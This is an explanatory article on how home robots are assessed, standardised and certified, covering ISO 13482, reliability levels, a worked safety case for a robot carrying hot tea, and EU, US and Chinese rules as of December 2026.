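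Researchers could test the statement by giving it to half of a group and showing the other half a badge that says "mathematically proven". They could then describe ten situations, five that the proof covers and five that it doesn't, such as a jammed doorbell, and ask everyone whether the warning is certain to come in each. People who read the statement might well trust the robot less on average, but if they gave more correct answers, they would have understood what the proof covers better than those who saw the badge.

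## What must be shown before a robot may be sold for home use?

To sell a home robot in the European Union, a company has to identify the robot's hazards, reduce the risks and declare that the robot meets the legal safety requirements, usually without an outside inspection. In the United States, no federal law seems to require safety approval for an ordinary home robot before it goes on sale. China has proposed mandatory standards for humanoids but has not adopted them yet. A company doesn't need a mathematical proof or a particular success rate to sell a home robot.

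*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a regulation as a rule, policy or law that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies. A maker's own declaration of compliance is therefore not certification, even if the maker has followed every relevant standard.

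### The robots that ISO 13482 covers

The main international safety standard for robots that help people outside factories is ISO 13482. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2014. It covers personal care robots, in particular these types:

- Mobile servant robots move around and do jobs such as fetching a cup. The Care-O-bot is one.
- Physical assistant robots support a person's body, like a powered frame worn on the legs.
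- Person carrier robots transport people.

A revised edition is close to publication. The draft that went out for comment, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots for personal and professional use. It drops the clauses on person carriers, has a detailed clause on wearable robots, and adds material on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts.

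The draft excludes toys, medical robots, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, and the cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, so it does not cover most of the robots people own today. It also mainly covers human safety and offers little protection to pets.

### From a hazard to a protective measure

The maker first lists the hazards. The draft's headings include batteries, extreme temperatures, noise, the shape of the robot, instability while carrying a load, collisions, navigation, and people's awareness that a robot is there. The maker then estimates each risk from how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduces the risks that are too high. Finally, the maker estimates the risks again in case a protective measure has created a new hazard.

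Protective measures have a fixed order of preference. For a robot that carries tea, they might be:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes or weakens the hazard itself. The robot carries only lidded cups and cooler drinks.
2. Safeguards and complementary measures. A sensor prevents the robot from lifting an open cup, and there is a stop button.
3. Information for use. The manual says to keep children away while the robot is carrying a drink.

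A lid protects even someone who has never seen the manual. A warning works only if people read it, remember it and can follow it, so it may achieve almost nothing in a home where someone has dementia.

The maker then has to verify and validate the measures, and a companion ISO document describes suitable tests, including tests for surface temperature, collisions and stability. Some of the numbers come from standards written for factories, including one that bases the position of safeguards on how fast people approach a machine. Under the draft, makers are to consider whether such data suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children.

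The draft covers the robot's choices in much less detail. Its section on "Autonomous decisions and actions" takes up only about one of more than 120 pages. Fisher and colleagues complained in 2020 that most existing standards contain little, if anything, about autonomy and uncertainty. Chance and colleagues add that most conventional processes assume engineers can define a system's requirements completely before it is used, which is unrealistic for a robot that adapts to its household.

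### How reliable a safety function has to be

Many protective measures, such as stopping the robot before it bumps into someone, depend on electronics and software. The maker has to work out how reliable each of these safety functions must be. In the draft, this depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and whether the person could avoid it. The required reliability is given as a performance level or a safety integrity level, two scales for how often a function may fail dangerously.

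ISO 13849-1, a general standard on control systems whose approach the draft adopts, has performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). Its chart uses similar questions. For a stopping function that protects a frail person in an armchair, the results would be roughly:

| What the robot carries | Severity | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open cup of very hot tea | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |
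| Lidded cup of cooler tea | Slight | Frequent | Hardly | c |

Level e allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and level c allows up to three per million. A failure counts as dangerous if the function would not work when someone needed it, even if nobody is hurt. With the lid and the lower temperature, the company can use a stopping function that fails up to 30 times as often, which is a good practical reason to start with the design of the cup.

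Testing alone could hardly confirm level e, because that would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the robot's design and data on how often components fail. For example, the design may include two separate sensor circuits that check each other, so that one broken wire stops the robot instead of disabling its protection.

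Such a calculation covers component failures. It doesn't show that a vision model will recognise a baby crawling under a blanket, since the model can miss the baby even when every component works. A robot whose learned planner stops for people therefore still needs a separate stopping function with simpler sensors.

### The wait for new standards

ISO registered the final draft of the new edition of its safety standard for service robots for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's status page for the edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, listed the draft as still in the approval phase. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), the new edition was still unpublished in September, so the 2014 edition remained current.

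Walking robots need extra rules because many of them fall over when they lose power. ISO is developing a standard for robots that have to balance actively, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June it was a committee draft, which comes before a final draft. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots, *Robotics* (2025), also excludes consumer products.

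A humanoid like NEO therefore has no safety standard of its own. The new ISO 13482 should help, since it has headings on mechanical stability, collisions and loss of power. But a general clause on stability is unlikely to specify how a 1.7-metre machine should fall when a toddler is on one side and a hot stove on the other. Sárosi also found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

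### Harm from relying too much

One criticism of the 2014 edition is that it ignores harm from over-reliance. For example, a woman who has stopped using her pill organiser because she relies on a robot's reminders might take a double dose if the robot repeats one. The robot would have contributed to a poisoning without touching her, overheating or falling over.

The new draft defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which could easily include a persuasive but wrong reminder, but none of its headings mentions over-reliance. The nearest are "mental stress", which someone who relies too much on a robot may not feel, and the short clause on autonomous decisions.

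Standards committees have a practical reason to be cautious. A laboratory can measure surface temperature in the same way for every robot, but reliance is harder to test because it varies from person to person and builds up over weeks. A standard could still require a month-long trial that includes some harmless false warnings, and set a minimum share of them that users must catch.

BS 8611, a guide that the British Standards Institution introduced in 2016, covers a broader range of harms. The designer identifies ethical hazards, assesses the risk, reduces it and checks the result, as in an ordinary risk assessment. These hazards include deception, loss of trust and addiction to a robot. For the medicine robot, a designer might conclude that the reminder should always ask the person to look at the pill organiser first. BS 8611 is only guidance, so makers don't have to follow it.

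The IEEE 7001 standard, which Chance and colleagues also describe, could help with part of the problem. It defines measurable levels of transparency for five groups of people with an interest in an autonomous system. If a robot shows when it last gave a reminder and whether the person confirmed it, a repeated reminder is easier to spot.

Some of the newest texts address reliance more directly. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that China's science ministry issued guidelines on 30 November. They call on developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities to prevent over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. They also recommend that robots be clearly marked as robots and that people be able to suspend or stop them.

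China's industry ministry then proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. According to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, it would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require a single control that turns off their emotional mode. Emotional dependence is a different problem from the double dose. A person who feels nothing for a robot can still stop checking its reminders, and turning off its emotional mode would not protect her.

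### The law in December 2026

In the EU, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, but the new ISO standards meant to help makers of humanoids comply are not ready. Some connected household appliances may come under the rules for radio equipment instead, so a maker first has to establish which law covers its robot.

EU law sets general requirements, and standards supply the technical detail. If the EU has formally recognised a standard as "harmonised", following it is still voluntary, but a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Where no harmonised standard exists, makers still have to assess the risks using current technical standards, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

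The EU's AI Act will affect home robots less directly than first planned. It would have placed extra duties on AI that serves as a safety component in machinery, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the Act. As a result, the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the main requirements will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead.

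The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties that remain in the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that still fall under the original section.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* presents the change as a way to avoid two overlapping sets of duties for the same machine. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the AI Act's obligations were designed specifically for AI, and that workers can die if AI responsible for protecting them fails. The objection applies equally to people who have robots at home. One set of rules is sensible if it contains the same protections as the AI Act. That depends largely on how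 quickly and fully the EU writes them into the Machinery Regulation.

Separate EU rules deal with security. Since August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to protect networks and personal data. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, as adopted, requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Its main requirements, including secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The Act also covers a maker's servers if the product needs them to work, which is important because the flaws in the Romo and Shark vacuums involved servers.

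US federal law works mainly after the sale. Makers have to report dangerous defects in consumer products, and the government can order recalls. Voluntary standards, such as UL 3300 for consumer and service robots, cover some of what the law doesn't require before sale. According to Le Fil Robotique, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, a US humanoid maker, has asked policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Industry engineers know the machines best, but Agility would also benefit commercially from lighter rules.

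China is moving towards binding rules for humanoids. In August its industry ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (People's Daily, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The standards would cover topics including safety, ways of grading a robot's capabilities, and unique identifiers.

On 2 December, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) proposed nine mandatory standards and invited comments until 9 December. The ministry is asking whether the nine projects should go ahead, so none of the standards binds manufacturers yet. One of the nine is the ethics standard, and the others cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data recording and sensitive personal data. Stan reports that three robot makers, including Unitree, are helping to draft the ethics standard.

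| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Published | Voluntary |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Final draft at last report | Voluntary once published |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots in industry | Committee draft at last report | Voluntary once published |
| BS 8611 | Published | Voluntary guidance |
| EU Machinery Directive | Applies until 19 January 2027 | Binding |
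| EU Machinery Regulation | Final, applies from 20 January 2027 | Binding |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Final, main duties from December 2027 | Binding |
| China's research ethics guidelines | Issued on 30 November 2026 | Guidance |
| China's plan for 100 humanoid standards | Draft from August 2026 | A plan for later standards |
| China's nine humanoid standards | Proposed projects | Mandatory if adopted |

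### A safety case for a hot drink

A safety case explains why it is safe to let a robot carry tea to a particular kind of person, which a list of the standards the robot meets doesn't do. The maker states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The numbers below are invented, except for the statistics.

The main claim is that the robot can carry a lidded drink of at most 60 °C to a seated adult, in a home without small children, with an acceptably low risk of scalding anyone. It rests on five smaller claims:

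| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The robot rarely drops or tips the cup. | 1,200 trips in ten homes without a fall | A new rug, a dog or a software update |
| B. A closed lid stays on if the cup falls. | 300 laboratory drops without a leak | A seal that wears out in the dishwasher |
| C. The robot lifts the cup only if the lid is closed. | A model check of the robot's rules | A resident who says the lid is closed when it is loose |
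| D. The drink is no hotter than 60 °C. | Tests of the robot's thermometer | A thermometer that drifts over time |
| E. There are no small children in the home. | A question during installation | Visiting grandchildren |

The tests found no failures, but by the usual calculation falls could still happen on up to 0.25% of trips, and the lid could still open in up to 1% of falls. If both rates are that high, the cup leaks on 0.0025 × 0.01 of trips, or one in 40,000. At four drinks a day, that is one leak in about 27 years in one home, but about one a day across 10,000 homes. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many leaks reach a person and how badly they burn. Claim D makes a leak less harmful, but water at 60 °C can still cause a serious burn in about five seconds.

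The weakest link is claim C. The property is easy to prove for the robot's rules:

□(lift_cup ⇒ lid_closed)

But the lid_closed flag can be wrong. Suppose the robot sets it when the resident presses a button marked "lid on", but on one trip in 20 the lid is loose and would come off in a fall. The chance that a fall causes a leak rises from 1% to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). The robot now leaks on one trip in about 6,700, about six times as often as before, even though the proof is still correct.

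The company can also use this to decide where to spend its money. Another 1,200 trips without a fall would halve the limit in claim A. A sensor that reliably detects a loose lid would remove almost all of the sixfold increase, and would probably cost less than the extra trips.

Claim E needs a remedy other than testing, because grandchildren may visit. The company could require an adult to confirm before each hot drink that no child is present, or build the robot to carry only cool drinks when it detects an extra person. If neither works well enough, the company should remove the hot-drink feature.

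Safety cases have a built-in bias because the person who writes one usually wants the robot to go on sale. The right-hand column partly corrects this bias, and it works best if someone outside the project fills it in. A company also has to revisit claim A whenever an update retrains the controller.

Chance and colleagues list several guides that could help. UL 4600 covers safety cases for fully automated vehicles. AMLAS sets out six stages for building safety assurance into the development of a machine-learning component, and SACE covers a whole autonomous system in a complex environment. AMLAS assumes that engineers train the component offline on labelled examples, so it would not be enough for a robot that kept learning in the customer's home.

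### Certifying decisions as well as hardware

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each in its own way. These layers all concern the robot's control, so they differ from the division into sensing, decisions and movement. For the robot with the tea, they would be:

- Reactions: fast, low-level control, such as keeping the cup level on a bumpy floor.
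- Rules: explicit requirements, such as never lifting an open cup.
- Principles: general priorities for cases where the rules conflict or don't fit, such as putting a person's safety before a delivery.

Engineers can test the reactions much as they test other machines, and can model-check the rules. The principles are harder to assess because people have to agree on them first. If the resident has fallen and the robot is holding her tea, it clearly should put down the cup and call for help, but it is less obvious whether it should call an ambulance against her wishes. The framework from Fisher and colleagues shows where such questions arise but leaves open what counts as a good decision.

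A certifier sometimes needs to know why a robot acted as it did. A robot might skip the five o'clock medicine reminder because it has wrongly recorded the reminder as already given, which is a fault, or because it is calling an ambulance, which may be the right thing to do. A log of the robot's movements would look similar in both cases, so the robot should also record the reasons for its actions.

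This is easier if the layers are separate programs. A single learned controller may mix all three, so a certifier can examine only its behaviour. A system with a separate planner is a little better, but the planner's rules and principles may both be hidden inside a language model. A maker who wants this kind of certification therefore has to design the robot for it from the start.

A robot that does less may also be easier to certify. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's level of autonomy (how little human supervision it needs) from its scope (how many things it does by itself). A vacuum cleaner that only crosses the floor and avoids obstacles has less scope than one that also chooses when to clean, and it may need less supervision. Similarly, a company could probably certify a robot that carries one type of lidded cup long before one that runs a kitchen.

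In 2023, Chance and colleagues outlined a broader assessment that covers trustworthiness as well as safety. The assessment depends on what the system is for, how much harm it could do and how much it does on its own. Assessors identify the qualities that matter for that use, such as reliability, security and transparency, and judge the system against a standard for each. They also consider "unintended users", who in a home would include visiting grandchildren.

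Some qualities, such as adaptability and fairness, lack suitable standards. Chance and colleagues suggest that for these qualities, expert groups representing the people affected should define and prioritise what the system has to achieve. This is reasonable, but it gives those groups a lot of power over the result. A robot that records every bedroom could pass an assessment that gave privacy a low priority, so the assessors should publish a result for each quality instead of one overall verdict.

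### Who does the checking

For most machinery in the EU, the maker itself assesses the risks, compiles the technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No one else has to check the machine before it is sold, so the CE mark on a robot doesn't by itself show that anyone other than the maker has checked it.

The Machinery Regulation makes an exception for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, which an outside body must assess. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of self-evolving systems as central to the rules. A robot that uses a laser scanner and a short fixed program to stop for people would normally fall outside this exception. If the robot relies on a learned vision model to stop, the maker may need the outside assessment, although it is less clear whether a model that no longer changes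 after training counts as self-evolving. Keeping learned models out of safety functions is usually good engineering, and the rule gives makers another reason to do it.

Test houses such as TÜV and UL do much of the independent checking. They have experience with many products and can refuse a certificate, but the maker normally pays them and chooses what to submit. A certificate for the battery and charger is useful, but it doesn't show that the robot will behave safely, for example by keeping bleach away from a baby's bottle.

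Regulators mostly act after a robot is on sale. European authorities can inspect products on the market and order their withdrawal, and US authorities can order recalls. This may be good enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, since a typical failure leaves a dirty floor. It is much less satisfactory for a robot that carries hot drinks to frail people, because the regulator may not learn of a fault until someone is injured.

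For robots of that kind, an outside assessor should examine the safety case before the sale and choose some of the test homes and hazards. A maker can prepare its robot for a test it designed itself, but would find it harder to prepare for hazards the assessor chose, such as a loose lid or an unfamiliar dog.
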